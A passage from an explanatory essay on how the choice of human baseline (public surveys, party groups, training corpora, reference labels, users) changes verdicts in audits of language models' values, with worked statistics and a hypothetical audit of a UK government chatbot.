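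Moving the baseline from 45% to 57% reverses the sign of A's gap, but A remains closer and aligned. A further move to 62% changes neither sign, but B becomes the closer model and A is no longer aligned.

Real comparisons can also keep the same direction from one baseline to the next while gaining or losing statistical significance. In Jessee and colleagues' surveys, the Supreme Court was to the right of the average American in all six years from 2020 to 2025, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of them. The cases also changed each year, so the baseline wasn't the only thing that varied.

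### Supreme Court cases and training text

Xu and colleagues asked whether models' answers about Supreme Court cases follow public opinion or the text that models learn from. They used 32 questions from surveys conducted in 2010, 2020 and 2021, including one about religious services during the pandemic. They tested eight models, which were GPT-4o, Gemma, T0, BLOOMZ, two sizes of Llama 3 and two post-trained versions of OLMo. Each question had three wordings, each with the answer options in both orders, and every model answered each of these six versions five times. The study measured a model's position on a case as the share of its 30 answers that sided with the Court.

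The researchers compared these positions with nine baselines. Four were the positions of all survey respondents, Democrats, Republicans and the justices. The other five came from the corpora Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile. To get a position from a corpus, the researchers searched it for keywords, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties to the case, and kept documents of up to about 4,000 words. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5, or marked it as unrelated. The researchers used the average rating in place of the share of people who support the ruling.

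For each pair of model and baseline, Xu and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation across the 32 cases. OLMo-Instruct's correlation with Dolma, its training corpus, was 0.63, and OLMo-SFT's was 0.57. Neither model correlated significantly with any of the human baselines.

This is a verdict reversal, because an auditor looking at the same answers would call OLMo aligned if the baseline were Dolma but not if it were the American public. The scores measure support for the Court, which took the liberal side in about a third of these cases, so the reversal doesn't show that OLMo is to the left of one baseline and to the right of the other.

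All the other models except BLOOMZ and T0 also correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. These include GPT-4o and Gemma, whose developers have not published the training data. The three corpora correlate strongly with one another, so here, as with Ceron and colleagues' corpora, a high correlation doesn't show which text a model learned from.

### Comparing two correlations

Researchers need to test the difference between the two correlations before concluding that a model is closer to its corpus than to the public. Drawing that conclusion because only the correlation with the corpus is significant is a common fallacy, according to Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) in *cocor*. With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.36 is significant at the usual 5% level and one of 0.34 is not, but the two are practically the same.

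The Williams test does this for two correlations that share a variable, which here is the model. Let a be the model's correlation with the first baseline, b its correlation with the second, c the correlation between the two baselines, and n the number of cases. Then

t = (a − b) × √{(n − 1)(1 + c) / [2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(a + b)²(1 − c)³]}

K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc

The test needs c because the two correlations are not independent. If the public and Democrats give similar answers, for example, a model that matches one will tend to match the other. With 32 cases, the difference is significant at the 5% level when t is above about 2.05 or below −2.05.

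The formula printed in Xu and colleagues' paper has a small error. It uses one of the model's own correlations in place of c in the factor (1 + c). In a worked example from Diedenhofen and Musch, the correct formula gives their published value of −2.77, while the misprinted one gives −2.88. The error doesn't affect the paper's results if the researchers' software used the correct formula.

Llama 3 70B correlated significantly with both RedPajama (0.53) and Democrats (0.48), but the difference between these correlations is too small to justify ranking RedPajama first. The t statistic for the difference would be only 0.24 if the two baselines were unrelated to each other, and about 0.5 even if they correlated at 0.8. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference. With unrelated baselines and this few cases, the correlation with Democrats would have to fall to about 0.06 before the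 test could distinguish it from 0.53.

T0 correlated significantly only with the public. The Williams test showed that T0 was closer to the public than to the Court, but it found no significant difference between T0's correlation with the public and its correlations with Democrats or any of the corpora. These results therefore don't show that T0 represents people better than text.

Both versions of OLMo correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the human groups, and so did GPT-4o. However, nine baselines give 36 pairwise comparisons per model, and at the 5% level one or two of those would appear significant by chance even if there were no real differences.

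### How much the Supreme Court study can show

With only 32 cases, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for OLMo-Instruct's correlation with Dolma runs from about 0.36 to 0.80. A moderate correlation with the public could also have gone undetected, since anything below about 0.35 is not significant. But if Dolma and the public are unrelated, the correlation with the public has to be below about 0.2 for the Williams test to show a significant difference from the 0.63 correlation with Dolma, so it is probably weak.

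The correlations also depend on how the researchers scored the answers. Across 28 of the cases, the published shares for Democratic and Republican respondents correlate at about −0.05 when the scores measure support for the Court, and at about 0.66 when they measure support for the conservative side.

The correlation is lower on the Court's scale because ten of those 28 rulings were liberal, so the difference between the parties changes direction from case to case, while on the conservative scale it always has the same direction.

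A steady lean in a model would lower its correlation with the public in the same way. So Xu and colleagues' low correlations with people could reflect such a lean, or disagreements about particular cases in no consistent direction. Rescoring the existing answers would help distinguish the two, and signed gaps on the conservative scale would show the direction of any lean.

The corpus scores are also open to question because Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, is one of the eight models in the comparison. If its ratings partly reflect its own view of a case instead of the document's, that alone will make its answers correlate with every corpus. Models with similar views would also show higher correlations, which could help explain why so many of them matched the same three corpora. A second classifier from an unrelated model family would be an easy way to check this, though human labels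 would be better.

The researchers compared Llama's ratings with a person's, and the rank correlation was 0.68, not far below the 0.76 between two people. This check covered 80 documents according to the paper's main text and 60 according to its appendix. Either number is small for 32 cases, at two or three documents each. The researchers also recalculated the scores many times, leaving out a random fifth of the documents each time, and the scores barely changed. That rules out a few odd documents as the cause, but not the keywords or the classifier, which were the same every time.

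Some of the scores look doubtful. For two rulings about access to Donald Trump's financial records, Dolma's average ratings were 1.56 and 1.51, which would mean that web text overwhelmingly opposed giving Congress and prosecutors access. About 61% of the public and 85% of Democrats supported the rulings. Perhaps Llama scored hostility to Trump as hostility to the ruling, or the statement it received was the wrong way round. Reversing just these two scores would change Dolma's correlation with Democrats from about −0.1 to about 0.2.

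The number of documents behind each score also varies, from 57 for a case about police entering a home without a warrant to 2,005 for one about immigrants who arrived as children. The correlation still weights every case equally.

Only the two OLMo models learned directly from the corpus that the researchers used. For the other models, the researchers approximated the training text with public corpora, using RedPajama for Llama 3, C4 for T0, and OSCAR and the Pile for BLOOMZ. Xu and colleagues also looked at OLMo's post-training data and found no significant correlation, but one of the two sets had relevant documents for only 15 cases and the other for only 10.

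The human baseline also combines more than one public. Ten of the questions come from the 2010 survey, more than 14 years before the researchers collected GPT-4o's answers in November 2024. Newer models have since replaced all eight that were tested. The study is good evidence that whether a model counts as aligned can depend on the baseline. The OLMo comparison is its strongest part because it uses the corpus the model was trained on. The broader claim that language models match their training text more closely than they match people needs more cases, more than one model family with a known corpus, and a classifier that isn't one of the models being tested.

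### Verdicts that hold up

The conclusion sometimes stays the same when the baseline changes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain and found the models centre-left in all three countries. In the Netherlands and Norway, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing populist parties. The parliamentary votes differed between countries as well as the parties, so the baseline wasn't the only thing that changed, but the consistent result makes it less likely that the centre-left finding comes from the peculiarities of one party system.

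*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared models' judgements about contracts with two human baselines, lay people and legal professionals. Most of the models were closer to lay people, even though a model trained on a great deal of legal writing might be expected to reason like a lawyer. An auditor who had only the professional baseline would have seen a gap without knowing that another group was closer.

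### Changing only the reference labels

*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) provides the cleanest swap of this kind, though it doesn't concern values. It examines a test of how well a system finds personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer service messages in six languages. The study kept the outputs fixed and changed only the reference labels, which define the correct answers.

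Two annotators, A and B, marked the personal information in nearly all of the 24,939 messages. The company then produced official labels from their work, and an expert independently relabelled a sample. For 2,628 messages with all four sets of labels, the researchers treated each annotator's labels as a system's output and calculated their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, first against the official labels and then against the expert's.

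| Output | Score with official labels | Score with expert labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A's lead over B | +2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |
| A's lead over B, Hindi only | +3.97 | −1.30 | −5.27 |

A was clearly better under the official labels, but the two were level under the expert's. A's lead fell by 1.97 to 3.87 points (95% confidence interval), so the drop is unlikely to be noise.

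In Hindi the lead changed sign, but B's lead of 1.30 with the expert labels is too small to distinguish from zero. The data show that the reference changed the comparison, but not that B is better than A by the expert's standard. The same distinction applies to a language model whose gap is clearly negative against one baseline and slightly positive against another.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues traced the effect to a default setting. When the annotators disagreed and no third person stepped in, the company's system kept A's labels 98.7% of the time. The official labels were therefore partly copied from A's, so A was partly scored against A's own labels. On the 135 messages where the official labels matched neither annotator, A's lead changed by only 0.10 points, but the sample is too small to show whether the effect would disappear without the copying. Xu and colleagues run a similar risk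 by using Llama 3 70B as both judge and subject.

The researchers suggest publishing a "reference-sensitivity band" next to a score to show how much the choice of reference can change it. Their band is 6.3 points, the top of the confidence interval for A's change, or 3.4 points if they use B's. Both figures apply only to this test, in which people, not language models, produced the outputs and most errors were disagreements about where a name or number begins and ends. Opinions have no correct answer for an expert to supply. The study is evidence that the choice of reference can change scores in general, but it doesn't estimate how much that choice changes a comparison of values.

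Rankings of language models can be fragile in the same way. *Whose Gold?* (2026) ranked six models by how often annotators preferred their answers, once with crowd workers and once with experts. Switching annotators changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points but didn't change the ranking. When the researchers resampled the test items, however, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. Two models less than about 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping. The ranking stayed the same mainly because one gap between models was large, and a longer list with smaller gaps would be more likely to change.

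Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) report in *STABLEVAL* that rankings based on majority votes become less stable as annotators differ more. If a human baseline for values keeps only the most popular answer to each question, a small change in the sample can flip that answer when opinion is nearly evenly split.

### A baseline-swap test

An auditor can run the same kind of experiment on a model's values without collecting new answers from the model. The idea is close to multiverse analysis, which *IPMAN* (2026) describes as testing one hypothesis with every defensible way of processing the data. A baseline-swap test varies only one choice, the baseline, and has five steps.

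1. Save one set of the model's answers, along with the model version, prompts, settings and date, and use it for every comparison.

2. Fix the questions and the measure. Every baseline needs answers to the same questions, so if one baseline lacks a question, drop it for all of them. For a claim about left and right, score every question in the same direction.

3. List the baselines before calculating any gaps. For each one, record the target population, the sample or text that represents it, its date and weights, and why someone could reasonably use it. Check that neither the model nor a close relative of it produced any of the labels.

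4. Calculate the signed gap from each baseline with its uncertainty. A bootstrap can do this by repeatedly redrawing the questions, the respondents and the model's answers at random, and recalculating all the gaps on each redraw. Using the same redraw of questions and model answers for every baseline makes the comparisons between baselines more precise.

5. Report every gap, the range from lowest to highest, and any reversal of sign, ranking or verdict.

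Suppose a model favours a group of policies in 45% of its answers, with a margin of error of 4 points. Three baselines have margins of 3 points each, so the margin for the difference between the model and each baseline is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

| Baseline | Share in favour | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| National sample | 60% | −15 ± 5 points |
| People under 30 | 48% | −3 ± 5 points |
| Regular churchgoers | 36% | +9 ± 5 points |

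The model is clearly below the national sample and clearly above churchgoers, so the gap changes sign between those two baselines. Whether it is above or below people under 30 is uncertain. If the gap from churchgoers were +2 instead of +9, the auditor could say that the baseline matters but not that the sign had reversed.

The range here is 24 points, the distance between the highest and lowest baselines. It would be the same for any other model that answered these questions. An auditor who reported the range without the individual gaps would be describing only how much people disagree with each other.

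Averaging the gaps would also be a mistake. In a typical multiverse analysis, every method estimates the same quantity, so the spread of results shows how uncertain that quantity is. But the gap from churchgoers and the gap from people under 30 are different quantities, and their average, +3 points, describes neither. The average would also change if the auditor added another religious group to the list.

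The list of baselines is the part of these studies most open to abuse. Someone who wants to show that a model leans left can try ten baselines and publish the most right-wing one, so researchers have to set the list before they see the results. Even an honest list has limits. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that a hand-made list of analyses reflects one analyst's idea of what is reasonable. It used AI agents to generate 4,392 analyses of a single question about immigration and support for welfare. A simpler safeguard for baselines is to have people who disagree about the model each propose some before anyone sees the results.

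Adding baselines doesn't always improve a comparison. Almost any model lies between two baselines if they are far enough apart, so an auditor can produce a reversal by adding an extreme group that has nothing to do with the claim. Each baseline should be a group that the claim could reasonably be about. For example, a claim about American voters can justify a comparison with Democrats and Republicans, but not with the population of Japan.

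## Which baseline suits which audit

The right baseline depends on what the audit is meant to find out. A developer who wants to know whether post-training moved a model to the left needs to compare it with the same model before post-training. Comparing it with a survey of Americans won't show this, because the model may already have been to their left. A government checking whether an assistant suits its citizens needs data on those citizens, and the training corpus is not a sample of them. The table lists a suitable baseline and a misleading one for each of six purposes.

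| Purpose of the audit | Suitable baseline | Baseline that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing where a value came from | The base model, and the training corpus if it is public | A national survey |
| Representing a public | A recent probability sample of that public | A forum or web text |
| Finding badly served groups | Each group's own answers | The national average |
| Checking political neutrality | The model's reply to the opposite request | The zero point of a political test |
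| Simulating survey respondents | Survey answers that the model has not seen | A standard of good advice |
| Tracking change between versions | Saved answers from earlier versions | A different survey for each version |

To trace a value, an auditor compares the assistant with earlier stages of the same model. Suppose 70% of the assistant's answers favour a policy, compared with 60% of the base model's answers and 55% of the public. The gap from the public then has two parts:

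15 = (70 − 60) + (60 − 55)

Post-training added 10 points, and the other 5 were already there. The survey alone shows only the total, so a developer might attribute all 15 points to post-training. The split assumes the same prompts work equally well on both models, which is doubtful because a base model continues text instead of answering questions.

A baseline meant to represent a public must come from people sampled from that public who answered the same questions as the model. Forum posts are a misleading baseline for this purpose because their huge number makes the margin of error look tiny.

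To find groups that a model serves badly, an auditor compares the model with each group separately. But a difference between the model's opinions and a group's doesn't prove that the model serves the group badly, since a religious user may get excellent help from a model whose questionnaire answers are far from hers. The auditor should also ask the model for advice that respects a stated belief, and have people who hold that belief judge the replies.

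Paired prompts suit a neutrality check because their result, unlike a test's zero point, doesn't depend on which statements the test's author happened to choose.

To measure changes between versions, the auditor gives the old and new models the same prompts and compares their answers directly. Alignment scores can miss a large change because they ignore direction. A model that moved from 15 points below the public to 15 points above on a yes-or-no question would keep the same score. Keeping one early version as a fixed reference also helps catch gradual shifts. If each of five updates moves the model 2 points to the left, comparing each version only with the one before would never trigger an alarm set at 3 points, even though the model has moved 10 points in total.

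If the survey and the model both change between audits, the cause of any difference in the results is unclear. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows a similar problem in a series about people. The share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, but Pew also changed the question between those years, so some of the rise may come from the new wording.

### Simulated respondents

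A simulation has to reproduce people as they are, including how much they disagree. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested 12 models on World Values Survey questions from ten countries. When a prompt named only the country, the models' answers varied much less than people's. The models also made larger errors for countries that are probably rare in training data, such as Ghana, than for the United Kingdom.

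The researchers did better by writing personas from real respondents' answers on core values, then having the models answer other questions from the survey as those people. The respondents' own answers to these other questions are a good baseline because the personas don't contain them. However, the models may have seen the published results, and the method can only simulate a population that has already been surveyed.

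The wording of the request matters too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three types of prompt on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey: saying that the user comes from a country, telling the model to play someone from that country, and asking how people there would answer. Asking how people there would answer worked best for three of the four models. An audit of a simulation should therefore use the prompts that the simulation will use.

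### When models answer more kindly than people

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* examines an error that matters a great deal in simulations. The researchers took 406 questions from three large surveys and a multi-country experiment on risky choices, and ordered each question's answers from least to most benevolent. They gave the models profiles of real respondents and told them to answer as those people. For a question with N options, the bias is

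bias = Σ (i / N)(Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the model's share for option i and Gᵢ is the human share. A positive result means that the model's answers are kinder or more socially approved than people's.

The average bias was 0.066 for harm aversion and 0.059 for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others approve of. One step on a five-option question is 0.2, so each of these is about a third of a step. Emotional softening showed almost no bias (0.001). The paper describes 18 models, but its main table lists 23. Averaging all 23 gives 0.068 and 0.062, so the discrepancy hardly affects the first two results.

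Post-training seems to be the main source of the bias. In the Qwen2.5 family, the post-trained model had a larger bias than its base model at four of five sizes. When the researchers gave three models deliberately malicious personas, the models' answers still didn't fall below the human average on harm aversion, social desirability or prosociality (concern for others). A simulated population built from these models would therefore contain too few callous people, even if the prompts specified them.

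The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. The models answered survey questions that a language model had reworded, while people answered the originals, so some of the gap may come from the rewording. People may also have hidden some of their less kind views from interviewers, as they may hide tax cheating, and that would make the true gap larger.

For simulations, the researchers propose a correction that divides out the model's default preferences:

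corrected share ∝ P(answer with persona) / P(answer without persona)^α

Suppose a model gives the kinder of two answers 70% of the time with a persona and 60% without one. With α = 0.5 the corrected share is about 66%, and with α = 1 it is about 61%. In the paper, α = 0.5 brought the averages close to the human averages, and α = 1 pushed some categories below them.

Someone who asks an assistant how to deal with a rude neighbour may be better off if it is more averse to harm than the average person. Making its advice as harsh as the average survey answer would probably not improve it. But kindness can also make advice worse. If a tenant asks whether her landlord is likely to return a deposit, an assistant that overestimates people's fairness will mislead her. The models that cleared posters whom a Reddit forum had blamed may have been too kind in this way. The study used only multiple-choice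 questions, so its results can't show how often kindness improves advice.

### Users or the whole population

An auditor of a chatbot could compare its values with those of its users instead of the whole country. Users receive the answers, so their opinions seem more relevant than those of people who have never used the chatbot. Users are also a different mix of people from the general population. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) gives the share of US adults who use chatbots by age. The other figures below are estimates based on rounded population shares.

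| Age | Share of US adults | Who use chatbots | Share of all chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 20% | 66% | 27% |
| 30 to 49 | 33% | 61% | 41% |
| 50 to 64 | 24% | 42% | 21% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 23% | 11% |

People over 65 make up about half as large a share of users as of adults. The age difference is even larger in Europe. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 in the European Union had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Use also rises with education, from 22% of people with little or no formal education to 49% of highly educated people.

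A different age mix doesn't always produce a very different baseline. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of older people. With the users' age mix, the average would be 41%, one point above the 40% for all adults.

That calculation assumes that users and non-users of the same age agree, which is unlikely on a question about AI. If u is the share of people who use a system, the difference between the two baselines is

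users − everyone = (1 − u) × (users − non-users)

About 49% of US adults use chatbots. If users and non-users are 20 points apart on some question, users are about 10 points from all US adults. The difference can be larger for less common uses. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that only 8% of US adults had used chatbots for that purpose. The same 20-point gap would put those users about 18 points from the public. A model that falls between the two baselines would appear to lean one way when compared with users and the other way when compared with the public.

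It also isn't obvious who counts as a user. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found in May that 65% had used a language model in the past week, although that sounds like a stricter test. Growth over those three months may not explain the whole difference, because the surveys asked different questions. Pew also found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results, so some people who never open a chatbot still read text written by language models.

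Auditors must also decide whether to weight each person or each conversation equally. In Pew's survey, 4% of adults used chatbots almost constantly, 12% several times a day, 8% about once a day and 25% less often. If those groups averaged ten conversations a day, three a day, one a day and one every three days, the most frequent users, 4% of adults, would account for 43% of the conversations.

The biggest problem with a user baseline is that the model can influence who is in it. If a chatbot's views drive conservatives away, the remaining users will be more liberal, and the chatbot will appear to match its users better than before. Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons for staying away, including lack of interest and worries about privacy and accuracy, but not dislike of the chatbots' values. The survey therefore can't show how many people stay away for that reason.

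Users are a sensible baseline for a product that people freely choose and that affects few others. For a public service, or a system that shapes what non-users read, the whole population is the better main baseline. User data can still help the auditor decide which questions to test.

### Whether a model should match the public

Even a perfect sample of the right population doesn't settle whether a model should agree with it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect people's different values. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the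 public considers acceptable at a given time.

Each kind of pluralism calls for different human data. A model that simulates a poll should be distributionally pluralistic, so its audit needs the share of people who give each answer. An audit of a steerable model needs answers from the group whose perspective the model takes, and an audit of an Overton model needs a list of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest building that list by surveying people and setting a minimum level of support. If 60%, 30% and 10% of people hold three different views, all three are reasonable under a 5% minimum, but only the first two are under a 15% minimum. A model that presents only the two most popular views would therefore pass at 15% and fail at 5%.

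*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionQA, the set of Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues used, as a common test of distributional alignment. OpinionQA's multiple-choice questions can't show whether a longer reply covers all the reasonable views. Developers have begun to train models for that coverage separately, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for teaching a single small model to cover those views.

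Those who favour public opinion in this dispute argue that matching it gives a model legitimacy, because millions of people consult these systems and nobody elected the developers. They say that if an assistant's answers on taxes or immigration are far from the public's, the developer is using its position to promote a minority view. They also argue that outsiders can check a model against public opinion, but not against the developer's own judgement.

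Opponents reply that a common view may be wrong. Most people in a country might hold a false belief about a vaccine or want to deny a minority its rights. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. They suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but then someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the baseline no longer depends only on how many people hold each view.

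Matching a distribution is also a strange goal for individual conversations. If 60% of the public supports a policy, the model would recommend it to 60% of the people who ask and recommend against it to the other 40%. The answers would be representative overall, but each user would get only one side, chosen by chance. Presenting the main views would serve users better.

A jury offers a more democratic alternative to copying a poll. In the version that Sorensen and colleagues describe, a representative group rates possible replies, and a formula combines the ratings u₁ to uₙ:

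w = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1. A larger α gives more weight to the least satisfied jurors. Suppose nine of ten jurors rate reply A 9 and the tenth rates it 1, while all ten rate reply B 7.

| α | Reply A | Reply B | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 7.0 | A |
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.0 | A |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | B |
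| Infinity | 1.0 | 7.0 | B |

The jurors' opinions are the same in every row, but the preferred reply depends on how much protection the formula gives the minority, so choosing a formula is a moral choice even when the jury is representative. Sorensen and colleagues warn that some formulas allow a tyranny of the majority, while a simple total can give fanatics with extreme ratings too much influence.

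The argument from legitimacy is strongest for questions about priorities, such as whether to spend more on roads or on schools, and weakest for questions of fact and basic rights. In all these cases, public opinion is more useful for measuring the gap between the model and the public than for deciding what the model should say. A developer may have good reasons for a gap, but it needs to know the gap exists in order to defend it.

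### An audit of a public-service assistant

GOV.UK Chat, a tool in the British government's app that uses official guidance to answer questions, illustrates how these choices fit together. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after its quiet release in March 2026. Demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The audit below is hypothetical and its results are invented.

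The government wants to know whether the assistant's advice on benefits is close to what the public thinks a public service should say. Public opinion is irrelevant where the law settles the question. Even if many people wrongly believe they can keep an overpayment, the assistant should tell them to return it. The audit therefore uses 40 situations that the guidance doesn't settle. In one, a woman who qualifies for a benefit feels uneasy about taking it and asks whether she should apply.

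The target population is all UK adults, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* presents the assistant as being for people across the UK. App users would be too narrow a group, because the app needs a fairly recent phone or tablet and has known problems with some assistive technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. The department also hopes the assistant will take pressure off call centres, which could affect people who never use it.

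The auditors interview a probability sample of 2,000 adults online, by post and in person. They add interviews until they have 400 people in each of four groups, which are people over 65, people who receive benefits, disabled people, and people without a compatible device. The extra interviews don't count towards the national figure. Everyone answers the same 40 questions about whether a public service should encourage the person to apply, give only the facts, or suggest other help first.

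The assistant answers each question ten times in each of three wordings, giving 1,200 replies in total. Two raters sort the replies into the same three categories. The auditors mix in replies by human advisers so the raters don't know which replies came from the assistant.

The auditors fix the decision rule before collecting any data. The assistant passes nationally if the whole 95% interval for its gap lies within 10 points of zero. For each group the limit is 15 points, and the intervals are wider (98.75%) because four tests give more chances of a false alarm. If an interval lies entirely beyond the limit, the auditors flag the group. If it crosses the limit, the result is undecided and they collect more data.

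Suppose the assistant encourages people to apply in 70% of its replies, with a margin of 4 points. The margins for people are calculated with 1.5 times the simple variance to allow for weighting and clustering.

| People compared | Favour encouragement | Assistant's gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 66% | +4 ± 5 points | Pass |
| People over 65 | 58% | +12 ± 9 points | Undecided |
| People who receive benefits | 74% | −4 ± 8 points | Pass |
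| Disabled people | 70% | 0 ± 9 points | Pass |
| People without a compatible device | 42% | +28 ± 9 points | Flag |

If 71% of app users favoured encouragement, auditing users alone would have shown a gap of −1 point and missed the flagged group. A random choice among three categories would encourage people 33% of the time, far below the rates for both the assistant and the public, which rules out chance as an explanation. Two random halves of the national sample would typically differ by about 2 points, so even the 4-point national gap is not much larger than that.

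The flag is a reason to look more closely at the replies before deciding whether to change anything. People without a compatible device may prefer help in person, in which case the assistant could mention a phone number or an office more often. The government might also decide that the assistant should encourage everyone who qualifies, even if some groups disagree. The audit report should describe that as a policy decision.

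### What an audit should disclose

Published guidance on human baselines mostly concerns tests of ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It also asks for the participants' results, their test conditions, and any differences between their test and the model's. A report with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

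These requirements also work well for audits of values, with one change. A test of ability may need experts, but a survey of values needs people who represent the target population, so the auditor should report their characteristics as well as their qualifications. Notes about the sample can matter a great deal. For example, Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Asian adults in the United States use chatbots, but according to a note, the estimate represents only those who speak English.

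An audit of a model's values should disclose at least the following:

1. The exact claim, its purpose and the decision rule, with the date on which the auditors fixed them.

2. The model version, settings, full prompts, number of answers per question and share of refusals.

3. The target population, and how the sample or text differs from it. For a survey, this includes recruitment, sample size, response rate, dates, languages and weights.

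4. Any difference between what people and the model had to do, including the wording and the answer options.

5. Who or what labelled the answers, how often the labels were wrong in a check, and whether a labelling model is related to the one under audit.

6. The signed gap and its uncertainty for every baseline and group tested, including those that showed nothing, along with the results of a baseline-swap test.

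7. The scores of a uniform baseline and of a second human sample on the same measure.

8. The reason why a gap from this baseline would be a fault, or a statement that the audit only measures the gap.

Most of these items take a few lines, and the prompts and answers can go in a public file. If privacy rules or a vendor's contract prevent that, an independent auditor could confirm that the published figures follow from the file.
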